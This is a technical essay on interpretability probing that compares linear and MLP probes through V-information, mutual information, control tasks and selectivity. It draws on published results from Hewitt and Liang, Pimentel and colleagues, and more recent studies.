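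Six of the part-of-speech estimates are below zero, although the true advantage cannot be negative. Each cross-entropy includes its own KL penalty, so the estimate equals the true advantage, minus the BERT mapper's penalty, plus the fastText mapper's penalty. If the BERT mapper's penalty is large enough, the estimate is negative. In Turkish, sampling error aside, the BERT mapper must have fallen short of the ideal by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText mapper did. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data. An ideal mapper could recover the word from BERT's activations and look up its fastText embedding, but an MLP would have to learn that look-up from examples.

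The positive estimates are no more reliable, since the same two penalties affect them. Pimentel and colleagues also tried one-hot inputs, which identify each word by its own position in a long vector and carry no other information. Because a one-hot input specifies the word exactly, the word's fastText vector can't contain more information. Yet the cross-entropy for English was 0.64 bits with one-hot inputs and 0.39 with fastText. When a word never occurred in training, its one-hot input gives the mapper no basis for a prediction, whereas its fastText vector is close to those of similar words.

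So these figures describe what an MLP could learn from a particular training set. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". A year later, two of them revised the framework in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021). They concede that with unlimited data and computation there would be no point in using a pretrained network. Their replacement measure, Bayesian mutual information, is how much information a learner with given starting beliefs can extract after a given number of examples. It can rise when a network processes the input, and it can be negative. With very little training data on grammatical relations, learners that read BERT-type activations did worse than learners that knew only how common each label was. Pimentel and Cotterell show that their measure approaches V-information as the data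 grow without limit.

### V-information: what a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of mappers, for example all linear mappers. Their conditional V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that any mapper in the family can reach or approach:

H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log2 f[r](t)]

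Here f[r](t) is the probability that mapper f gives to label t after reading r. H_V(T) is the same quantity for mappers that receive no activations. V-information is the difference:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible function, this is mutual information. If V contains only linear mappers, it is the number of bits by which the best linear mapper lowers cross-entropy compared with predicting from the label frequencies alone. Experimenters who report a linear mapper's held-out cross-entropy are already estimating this quantity.

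Xu and colleagues impose one requirement on the family, which they call optional ignorance. If a mapper in the family can output certain probabilities, the family must also contain a mapper that outputs those probabilities for every input. Linear mappers meet this requirement because their weights can all be set to zero, leaving only the constants. The requirement guarantees that V-information is never negative, because ignoring the activations is always an option.

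V-information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. In Xu and colleagues' example of encrypted messages, an unlimited reader can break the code, so an encrypted text and its plain version are equally informative to that reader about any topic. If V consists of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text has almost no V-information and the plain text has plenty, so decryption increases it. The argument for the inequality assumed that the reader could apply f first. A reader limited to V often can't, so applying f beforehand can increase the V-information. A network's layers can do this for a mapper.

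*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) raises the same objection to assuming computationally unlimited readers. It proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from a dataset.

With V-information, we can't say how much information the activations contain until we choose a family of mappers, V. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and deliberately avoid saying which family is correct. Lee and Kondor propose a test that a family should pass. Two networks can carry out the same computation with their activations in different coordinates, so they argue that a family shouldn't be affected by an affine change of coordinates (one that multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix and adds constants). Mappers that read one unit at a time fail this test, since a rotation can spread one unit's content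 over many. Linear mappers and MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units and unrestricted weights both pass, so the test alone can't determine which of the two to use.

### The gain as a difference between two families

V-information turns the comparison of two mappers into a comparison of two families. Let L be the linear mappers and M the MLPs. The gain in bits is

I_M(R→T) − I_L(R→T) = [H_L(T|R) − H_M(T|R)] − [H_L(T) − H_M(T)]

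*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) lists such comparisons, with the same inputs and labels but different families, among the framework's main uses.

The difference can't be negative if two conditions hold. First, M must contain every mapper in L. Xu and colleagues prove that adding mappers to a family never raises its V-entropy, so the first bracket is then zero or more. Second, the two families must do equally well without the activations, which makes the second bracket zero. Otherwise the larger family's advantage might come mainly from guessing the label frequencies better. Softmax mappers with adjustable constants can match any label frequencies, so the linear mappers and MLPs described earlier meet the second condition.

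They can meet the first one too. An MLP can copy a linear mapper's score s for a label with two hidden units, since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s. For 45 part-of-speech tags, 90 hidden units are enough. But not every complex family contains the linear one. The quadratic mapper mentioned earlier reads only 50 activations, so it can't reproduce a linear mapper that reads 4,096, and its V-information could be lower than the linear mapper's.

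An estimated difference can be negative even when the true difference can't. In the example of the striped images, the estimate would be 0.22 − 0.28 = −0.06 bits. If a larger test set confirmed that figure, training would have failed to find the best MLP. Frey and Ethayarajh note that training isn't guaranteed to find the best member of a large family. Xu and colleagues bound the error from using a finite sample. Their bound grows with the family's ability to fit random labels and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. For both reasons, V-information is harder to estimate accurately for the more complex family.

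### A worked case: XOR

In the first section's example with two activations, the concept is present exactly when h1 and h2 differ, a relation known as XOR (exclusive or). If the four combinations are equally common, the label has 1 bit of entropy. The two activations together determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. Each activation alone has 0 bits of information about the label, which is why *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses XOR as its standard example of information that exists only in a combination.

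A linear mapper gives each case a score s = w1h1 + w2h2 + b, and a positive score means "present". The margin is s when the concept is present and −s when it is absent, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

| h1, h2 | Concept | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Present | w1 + b |
| 0, 1 | Present | w2 + b |
| 0, 0 | Absent | −b |
| 1, 1 | Absent | −w1 − w2 − b |

The four margins add up to zero for any weights, so they can't all be positive, which means no linear classifier separates XOR. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits this result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Three of the margins can be positive, because the rule "present if h1 + h2 is greater than 0.5" fails only when both activations are 1. The best linear threshold therefore has an accuracy of 75%.

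Logistic regression, the linear mapper that outputs probabilities, extracts nothing. Its cross-entropy on a case with margin m is log2(1 + e^(−m)) bits. This function is convex, so its average over the four cases is at least its value at the average margin. The average margin is zero, and log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The mapper reaches that minimum by setting all its weights to zero and giving every case a probability of 0.5. Its V-information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits. (Ordinary linear regression ends up in the same place. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) reports that it returns the constant 0.5.)

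The MLP with two hidden units from the first section gets all four cases right. Scaling up its output weights brings the probability of the correct label arbitrarily close to 1. Its cross-entropy approaches zero, so its V-information is 1 bit.

The linear family has 0 bits of V-information even though a threshold rule reaches 75% accuracy, because logistic regression has to derive its probabilities from the score by a fixed formula. Its one confident mistake adds at least as much to the cross-entropy as the three correct answers remove. A predictor that applies the same threshold but can assign any probability to each side would do better. The "absent" side contains only the case 0, 0, so the predictor can give the concept a probability of 0 there. On the other side, two of the three cases are positive, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The predictor's cross-entropy is 0.75 × 0.92 =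 0.69 bits, and its V-information is 0.31 bits.

| Family | Lowest cross-entropy | V-information |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Linear threshold with free probabilities | 0.69 bits | 0.31 bits |
| MLP with two hidden units | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first two readers are both "linear" in the everyday sense, so a description of the family must specify its outputs as well as its boundaries.

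In practice, a flexible family reaches its limit only if it is trained well. *Entropy from Machine Learning* (2019) built a dataset with 50 XOR relations and used classifiers to estimate its entropy. Logistic regression greatly overestimated it. A nonlinear classifier made of decision trees came closer, but it needed at least 400 trees, instead of the default 100, to get the entropy right.

The three activations a, u and v from the previous section are a milder case. The trained linear mapper uses only a and has a cross-entropy of 0.24 bits, so its V-information is 0.76 bits. The MLP's V-information is 1 bit, so its four-point gain in accuracy corresponds to 0.24 bits of V-information.

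### Is "information or capacity" a false dichotomy?

If "information" means mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues are right. Suppose the MLP's two-point gain on parts of speech came entirely from learning which words tend to be nouns. The MLP could do this only because the activations identify the words, and a mapper with unlimited capacity could use that identity in the same way. The activations therefore contain the information and the MLP had the capacity to use it, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two was responsible. The same is true of any improvement in cross-entropy on new examples, once a researcher has ruled out chance and selection on the test data.

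The argument fails when the question is how much information a limited mapper can extract. Consider two networks that both receive h1 and h2. The first passes them on unchanged. The second computes ReLU(h1 − h2) and ReLU(h2 − h1) and passes those on. Both sets of activations have 1 bit of mutual information with the XOR concept. Logistic regression extracts 0 bits from the first network and 1 bit from the second. Replacing it with an MLP gains 1 bit on the first network and nothing on the second. With the first network, the mapper has to do the nonlinear computation that the second network has already done. Mutual information can't capture this difference between the networks.

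Hewitt and colleagues answer Pimentel and colleagues along these lines. Pimentel and colleagues infer from the data-processing argument that looking for syntax in activations makes little sense. Hewitt and colleagues accept the argument but infer that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." The second conclusion seems better, because a measure that gives the same value to a trained network, an untrained one and a numbered list of sentences doesn't measure what researchers want to know about networks.

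A positive difference in V-information between the two families shows that the activations contain some usable information that a linear mapper can't extract, but not whether the network did anything to produce it. In the first network, for example, the MLP gains a full bit from activations that are just a copy of the input. Testing whether the network contributed requires a comparison with a baseline such as the input itself, for which Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing.

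V-information also does not distinguish a general rule from a memorised list, because it is defined using the best mapper in the family, however many examples it would take to find that mapper. If the activations include a one-hot code for each word, even a linear mapper can store a separate label for every word in the vocabulary, and those labels count fully towards V-information.

### The research goal decides which quantity to measure

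Neuroscientists have had much the same debate. They fit "mapping models" between brain recordings and features of a stimulus or neural network, and most use linear ones. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue that neither linear nor nonlinear models suit every study, because studies have different goals.

Some researchers want to know only whether a brain area carries any information about a feature. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of finding traces of an imagined scene in the primary visual cortex. They say such a result could be valuable even with a highly unconstrained nonlinear mapping, if the mapping predicts held-out data better than chance. A doctor who wants to predict from a scan whether mild cognitive impairment will turn into Alzheimer's disease within a year also has no reason to restrict the mapping. In both cases, the relevant quantity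 is mutual information, or as much of it as the available data allow one to extract. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best mapper is therefore sound for these purposes, as it is for a safety monitor.

Other studies compare sets of features, for example to find out whether an early or a late layer of an image network better predicts activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. A powerful mapping could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and erase the difference between them. Such comparisons need V-information with a restricted family of mappings, and the family must be the same for every layer or network. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* similarly kept linear mappers when comparing models, because nonlinear ones improved accuracy for all the models without changing the conclusions.

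A third goal is to find out what information one brain area makes available to the next. Researchers usually justify linear mappings for this goal by arguing that they approximate what a downstream neuron can read out. Ivanova and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. First, some studies pool recordings from the whole brain, and no downstream area reads from all of it. Second, real neurons probably read from few inputs and combine them nonlinearly, so the linear family is too narrow in one respect. Third, it is too broad in another, because a linear mapping can decode orientation from scans of the primary visual cortex by using biases in how the cortex maps the visual field, which are distinct from the activity of the cell columns that respond to particular orientations. Ivanova and colleagues recommend treating a mapping's complexity as a matter of degree instead of dividing mappings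 into linear and nonlinear.

Concept-based explanation usually has this third goal. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), an internal state represents something only if it carries information about it and the system itself can exploit that information. Someone who explains an image classifier by saying that it represents stripes at a certain layer normally means both. The appropriate family V would then be the functions that the network's remaining layers can compute. Those layers are nonlinear, and two ReLU units in the next layer are enough to compute XOR. A linear mapper may therefore be too weak for this purpose, and an MLP is not necessarily too powerful. But even a well-chosen family covers only what the later layers could compute from the activations, and the network may never compute it.

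## What do control tasks and selectivity show about a gain?

V-information fully counts what a mapper gains by memorising words and their labels, as long as the same words turn up again. To measure how much a mapper can memorise in this way, Hewitt and Liang trained mappers on a control task, which can only be solved by memorising. A mapper's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

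In their best-known result, on parts of speech, replacing a linear mapper with an MLP added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. They concluded that the MLP's extra capacity might explain its small gain. This is only a possibility, because a mapper with a large capacity for memorising may not have used it on the real task.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang build the control task for parts of speech by drawing one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and giving it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence of the training and test data. Common tags are drawn more often than rare ones, so the tag frequencies resemble those of the real task. Each word's tag is drawn independently, so a mapper can predict it only by identifying the word from its activations and recalling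 the tag it learned for that word.

Their other task is dependency edge prediction, in which the mapper must find each word's grammatical parent. The control version needs rules that work for sentences of any length, so each word is randomly assigned one of three: its parent is always itself, always the first word, or always the last word.

Even a perfect memoriser makes mistakes on a control task, because some test words never occur in training. If 97% of the words in the test sentences also occur in training, and guessing succeeds on 10% of the other 3%, the highest expected accuracy is 97% + 0.3% = 97.3%.

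Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus with hand-annotated grammar. They trained on 39,832 sentences and took their activations from the first trained layer of ELMo. By default, the MLPs had 1,000 hidden units per layer, and no mapper had any regularisation. The results, in per cent, were:

| Task | Mapper | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
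| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear mapper also memorises a lot, predicting the correct random tag 71.2% of the time. Accuracy counts every occurrence of a word, so a mapper can score well by learning the labels of a few hundred very common words.

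On dependency edges, the MLP with one hidden layer gains 3.3 points on the real task and 10.6 on the control task. Hewitt and Liang don't dismiss this gain. It is their evidence for syntax that a bilinear mapper can't extract, and they accept that a researcher might prefer an MLP here. (Their text gives the bilinear mapper a selectivity of 16.7 in this comparison, but according to their table it reached 16.7 only with dropout, and the default figure is 6.6.)

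The second hidden layer adds another 1.6 points on dependency edges while control accuracy falls by a point. This gain is therefore unlikely to come from a greater ability to memorise words, although the deeper MLP may still be computing more of the syntax itself.

A selectivity below zero means that the mapper was more accurate on the control task than on the real one. This is unsurprising when each word has only three possible rules instead of 45 possible tags, and it makes selectivities on the two tasks hard to compare.

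### Which limits on capacity worked

Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to lower control accuracy without losing much accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way of restraining a mapper at the time, but it didn't work reliably. On parts of speech, it lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. A likely reason is that dropout helps a mapper apply what it has learned to new examples, which also raises control accuracy because the same words return in new sentences.

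Stopping training early made little difference on parts of speech, though it helped MLPs on dependency edges. Training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech mappers more selective, which suggests that real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. On dependency edges, using fewer sentences lowered accuracy too much. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked only at some strengths. For parts of speech, the simplest remedy was to shrink the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10.

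Hewitt and Liang picked one setting per mapper by hand, aiming for high accuracy and high selectivity together:

| Task | Mapper | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear, weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer, weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
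| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers of 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

A rank-10 linear mapper first reduces the activations to 10 weighted sums and then computes its scores from those. It has almost exactly as many parameters as an MLP with 10 hidden units. With 1,000 activations and 45 tags, the numbers are 10,495 and 10,505. The two mappers differ only in the ReLU and its ten constants, yet the MLP remembers 16.6 points more of the random labels. Control tasks therefore pick up a kind of capacity that counting parameters would miss. (One passage in the paper gives this MLP 45 hidden units instead of 10. It would then be about as large as the unrestricted linear mapper, which still memorised less, at 71.2%.)

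The dependency rows show how much a gain can depend on settings. With a little weight decay, the bilinear mapper improves from 89.0% to 91.0% and overtakes the selective one-layer MLP, turning the 3.3-point gain into a loss of half a point. If each mapper gets the settings that made it most accurate in Hewitt and Liang's tables, the one-layer MLP reaches 93.8% (with dropout) and leads by 2.8 points. So their inference about nonlinearly stored syntax still holds when the bilinear mapper is better tuned, but anyone who reports such a gain should first check that the simpler mapper is well tuned.

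### Control accuracy across ELMo's layers

Earlier studies had found that mappers label parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first trained layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang doubted that the first layer represents grammar better. That layer is closer to the word vectors, so it may just make the words easier to identify, and a mapper can often predict the part of speech from the word.

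Their control tasks support this. The control accuracies below are the accuracies minus the reported selectivities. The untrained version runs a network with random weights on ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Linear, real | MLP, real | Gain | Linear, control | MLP, control | Gain on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained version | 96.3 | 97.1 | 0.8 | 75.7 | 95.5 | 19.8 |
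| First trained layer | 97.2 | 97.3 | 0.1 | 71.2 | 92.8 | 21.6 |
| Second trained layer | 96.6 | 97.0 | 0.4 | 65.2 | 88.2 | 23.0 |

For both mappers, words are easiest to look up from the untrained version and hardest from the second trained layer. Yet the MLP is about as accurate on the second layer (97.0%) as on the untrained version (97.1%). Since words are harder to look up from the second layer, Hewitt and Liang conclude that the MLP must be relying on something the network learned. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that training taught that layer nothing about parts of speech.

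Mappers on the second layer are more selective than those on the first in three of the four comparisons, not in all four as the paper says. The exception is the bilinear mapper on dependency edges, whose selectivity is 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

The same table is less helpful for explaining the gains. The largest gain is on the untrained version, where the MLP has the smallest advantage on the control task. If the gains came from a greater capacity to memorise words, one might expect the largest gain where that advantage is largest. Three gains of less than a point are weak evidence, but they don't support inferring the size of a gain from the control task.

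### Could memorise, or did memorise?

The MLP's 92.8% accuracy on the control task shows how well it does when memorising is the only option. It may not rely on memorising in the real task, which also has general rules that training may find instead. Hewitt and Liang themselves cite earlier work on networks that can fit completely random labels and still learn useful rules from real ones.

Another problem with selectivity is that we should expect it to fall whether or not the gain is genuine, because the real task leaves much less room for improvement than the control task. The linear mapper scores 97.2% on parts of speech, leaving 2.8 points to gain, and 71.2% on the control task, leaving 28.8. If ELMo stored the part of speech of every word the linear mapper got wrong nonlinearly, and the MLP recovered all of it, the MLP would score 100% on the real task. With its control accuracy of 92.8%,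 its selectivity would still be only 7.2, far below the linear mapper's 26.0.

Comparing the shares of errors removed reduces this problem. On parts of speech, the MLP removes about 4% of the linear mapper's errors on the real task and 75% on the control task. On dependency edges, the one-layer MLP removes 30% on the real task and 60% on the control task. This comparison helps show whether a gain is negligible, but not where it came from.

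The headroom problem affects recent work too. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear mappers and MLPs on 25 language models and six languages to predict two concepts, a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the dictionary word it belongs to, such as "walk" for "walked"). Their "linear separability gap" is the MLP's selectivity minus the linear mapper's, which equals the gain on the real task minus the gain on the control task. For lexemes, the gap was consistently negative, even though the MLPs were slightly more accurate. For inflection, it was negative on average but varied widely.

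Li and Subramani take a negative gap to mean that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. But the gap is negative whenever the MLP improves accuracy more on the control task than on the real one, and on English inflection the linear mapper was already 90% to 100% accurate, so the MLP could gain at most 10 percentage points. With its 64 hidden units, the MLP also has fewer weights than the linear mapper when there are more than about 70 lexemes to choose from, so it doesn't have extra capacity in that sense.

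Their selectivity for lexemes was close to zero at every depth, and they attribute most of the high accuracy in early layers to surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that the word form almost entirely determines both the lexeme and the random label. Both tasks then require identifying the word and looking up its label, so we should expect similar scores even from a network that represents lexemes perfectly.

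High selectivity can mislead in the other direction, because a mapper can memorise more about real tags than its control accuracy suggests. It has to learn random labels word by word, but real tags are much easier to memorise in bulk because similar words tend to share a tag and often have similar activations. The linear mapper's selectivity of 26.0 therefore doesn't guarantee that its 97.2% accuracy reflects grammar that the network computed.

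Only a mapper's performance on the real task can show whether it did memorise. In the Czech–English translation model, the comparison of real-task performance on seen and unseen words pointed to memorising on the encoder output but not on the word embeddings.

### Pimentel and colleagues' objections

Pimentel and colleagues agree that mappers need a baseline, but they object to this one for three reasons. First, they consider the control task trivial and unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so context never matters. The best solution needs no learned parameters. It looks up each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. In the earlier example with 3% new words, it would score 97.3%, which is the ceiling.

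One can reply that this look-up is trivial only for a program that receives the word. A mapper receives a vector and has to work out the word from it, and the control task is supposed to measure how well it does so. But the objection is partly right, because real tagging requires some use of context, and a control task doesn't measure a mapper's ability to use it. Hewitt and Liang suspected that their MLPs were combining signs of plurality with signs of being a name, which takes computation rather than a look-up. Random labels for words can't measure how much computation of this kind a mapper does by itself.

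Pimentel and colleagues also question whether memorising is a flaw in a mapper. Knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, most obviously of words, and choosing mappers for high selectivity means favouring those that memorise poorly.

This objection would be strong if the mapper were the system under study. A language model that has memorised which words are usually nouns has learned something about English. But if the mapper learned this from its own training labels, we have found out nothing about the language model. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang on the ground that the network learning a task is different from the mapper learning it. The objection is still a reason not to use selectivity as a target, because if the network stores a concept as a long list of separate cases, the most selective mapper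 may be the one least able to read that list.

Pimentel and colleagues' last objection is that low selectivity doesn't mean a wrong reading. Hewitt and Liang had given two examples of MLPs misleading researchers: the MLPs that labeled "Systems" as a plural name, and the second ELMo layer, which looked no better than the untrained version until they considered selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from both. The MLPs were more accurate overall, so they misread the activations less often than the linear mappers did. The linear mapper scored higher on the second layer than on the untrained version, but this shows only that the information in the second layer is easier to extract.

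On the first example, their argument assumes that a mapper with fewer wrong tags also gives a truer picture of the network. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since a tagger trained on raw text might be more accurate than both mappers. Hewitt and Liang worried less that the MLPs made mistakes than that these mistakes seemed to come from the MLPs' own calculations, though they presented this only as a hypothesis. On the second ELMo layer, the two sides hardly disagree. Whether information is "easier to reach" is close to what Hewitt and Liang wanted to know, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

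### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang write that, by construction, only the mapper itself can learn a control task. The mapper does have to learn the random labels itself, because the network that produced the activations was never trained on them. But the mapper also has to identify the word, and the activations may make that easy or hard.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into this by accident. They were testing a way of reading concepts without a separate classifier. They rewrite each example as a question to GPT-2, an early language model, and train only a prefix, a set of vectors placed in front of the question. They expected this method to learn little by itself. As a check, they compared it with ordinary mappers on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters reset to random values. Accuracies are in per cent:

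| Network | Method | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random | Prefix | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the random network, the prefix barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), so it seemed to learn very little by itself. On the trained network, it had the highest control accuracy of the three methods, so it was the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure. Li and colleagues explained this contradiction using the random network's control scores. The random labels were just as arbitrary there, but all three methods predicted them much less accurately, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the mapper.

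In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained version had the highest control accuracy, probably because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only what came after them, so the words stayed easy to identify. Li and colleagues randomised everything and trained their mappers for only one pass through the data. The random network's activations probably still distinguished the words, but not in a way that a mapper could quickly learn to use.

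This seriously complicates comparisons between networks or layers, because a low selectivity may mean that the mapper is powerful or that words are easy to identify from the network's activations. It matters less for a gain, because both mappers read the same activations. Even so, how much better an MLP memorises than a linear mapper depends on the activations as well as on the two mappers. In Li and colleagues' results, the difference is 20.8 points on the trained network and 10.0 on the random one.

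On the real task, by contrast, the MLP gains 4.5 points on the trained network and 9.1 on the random one. On the random network, its gains on real and random labels are nearly equal, as we would expect if its advantage were mostly in looking up words. But the linear mapper read only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP read a learned mixture of all twelve, so some of the MLP's advantage may come from better activations.

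### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Pimentel and colleagues replaced control tasks with control functions, which keep the real labels and degrade the activations instead. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two methods come to the same thing. Their argument works with cross-entropy instead of accuracy. For real labels T and activations R, a mapper's cross-entropy is

H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

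where KL is the mapper's penalty for falling short of the true probabilities. The same formula holds for the control labels, written C here. Subtracting the real cross-entropy from the control one gives a version of selectivity in bits:

[H(C) − I(C;R) + KL_C] − [H(T) − I(T;R) + KL_T]

Now suppose that the control labels are independent of the activations. Then I(C;R) is zero, and since H(C) and H(T) are fixed, the result is

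I(T;R) + KL_C − KL_T + a constant

With a control function c, the corresponding difference is I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) + KL_c(R) − KL_T, where KL_c(R) is the penalty of the mapper that takes the degraded activations as input. If those activations carry no information about the real labels, I(T;c(R)) is also zero and the two expressions have the same form. KL_C and KL_c(R) are then the penalties of mappers whose input carries no information about the labels they predict. Such mappers only have to learn how common each label is, so Zhu and Rudzicz treat the difference between the two penalties as irrelevant. They also assume that mappers with the same settings fit the real labels equally well under both methods.

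The algebra is correct, but Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't meet the independence condition, because its labels depend on the word and the activations identify the word. If they identify it perfectly, I(C;R) equals H(C) and the two cancel. This leaves KL_C − KL_T plus a constant, where KL_C now measures how far the mapper falls short of perfect memorisation. A control task is meant to measure that shortfall, so KL_C can't be ignored. Pimentel and colleagues' main control function doesn't meet its condition either, since a word's fastText vector carries most of the information about its part of speech. The equivalence therefore holds between a control task that no mapper can learn and a control function that removes all the relevant information, and neither paper used those.

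Zhu and Rudzicz also tested the agreement in practice. They trained MLPs on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked them by selectivity in accuracy and by the advantage over a control function in bits. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single method were similar, at 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are so low that a mapper's rank on one measure is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. The experiment is better evidence that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy matters than that the two controls agree.

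Zhu and Rudzicz use the same formula to defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between information in the activations, which they identify with a large I(T;R), and learning by the mapper, which they identify with a small penalty. Either can produce a low cross-entropy. This works for comparing different networks, but when two mappers read the same activations, I(T;R) is the same for both. Under the formula, any gain in bits then comes from a smaller penalty, even if the network computed the concept and stored it nonlinearly.

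### How recent studies build their controls

Many papers from 2026 cite Hewitt and Liang but give each example its own random label. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation in language models, shuffled all the labels before training and got a control accuracy of 48.75%, close to the 50% expected by chance. *Cosine Misleads* drew a random answer for each of its 191 questions and tested on questions outside the training set. It presents this as a check on the mapper's capacity, but a mapper of any capacity would score at chance on unseen questions with random answers.

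Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, used a more careful control task. Jiang trained small networks on tasks with a changing state, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and read that state from the activations at every position. Because depth changes by one step at a time, the labels within a sequence depend on each other. Jiang therefore shuffled whole sequences of labels, giving each input another input's complete series of depths. This preserves the order of the labels and how common each depth is at each position. On the bracket task, average control accuracy stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%, while predicting from position alone gives 24.23%. The mappers trained on the real labels reached 100%.

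The shuffled-label control rules out the possibility that the mappers succeeded by exploiting typical depths at each position. On the real labels, Jiang found that an MLP beat a linear mapper by at most 0.75 points (99.96% against 99.21%) at the layers where each network's state becomes readable, and by about 6 points in one early layer. The control can't show whether extra capacity explains these gains, because an MLP should score no better than a linear mapper on the shuffled labels.

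The meaning of a high selectivity therefore depends on how the researcher assigned the random labels. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property, while low selectivity leaves open whether the mapper exploited spurious features. They are right to be cautious about low selectivity, but their reading of high selectivity is too generous, especially as they describe a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs. If every example has its own random label, any mapper that works at all on the real task will have high selectivity.

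Another option is to make word look-up impossible. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in words, argues that control tasks don't apply to its mappers because no word appears in both the training and the test data. This is a good argument, because a memorised list of words is useless on new words, so there is no need to estimate how long a list the mapper could store. The paper also argues that a single linear layer has very little capacity for memorising, but the 71.2% in Hewitt and Liang's table weakens that argument. Even with separate training and test words, a mapper could still count the letters itself if the activations preserve the spelling.

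In *Excess Separability* (2026), the concept is whether a test question belongs to a set that the model may have seen in training or to one that it has not. The sets may also differ in other ways, such as style, so the paper requires two controls: random labels, and the strongest classifier that one can build from the surface differences between the sets. The second control is more demanding because it measures how well those differences alone predict the real labels.

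Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use both kinds of control to distinguish what a mapper could do from how much doing it improves its accuracy. They had language models solve problems step by step, and copied the activations from each point in the written reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear mapper then had to predict from the activations which copies would lead to the right answer. Copies from early points in the reasoning did so more often than copies from late ones, so a mapper could score well just by recognising the position.

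One control gives every position a single random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so that each position keeps its true success rate and nothing else remains to be learned. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was:

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
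| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

With random labels, where only position mattered, the mappers recognised positions well enough to reach an AUROC of about 0.6 (chance is 0.5). The shuffled labels showed that this ability contributed only 0.03 to 0.05 on the real success rates.

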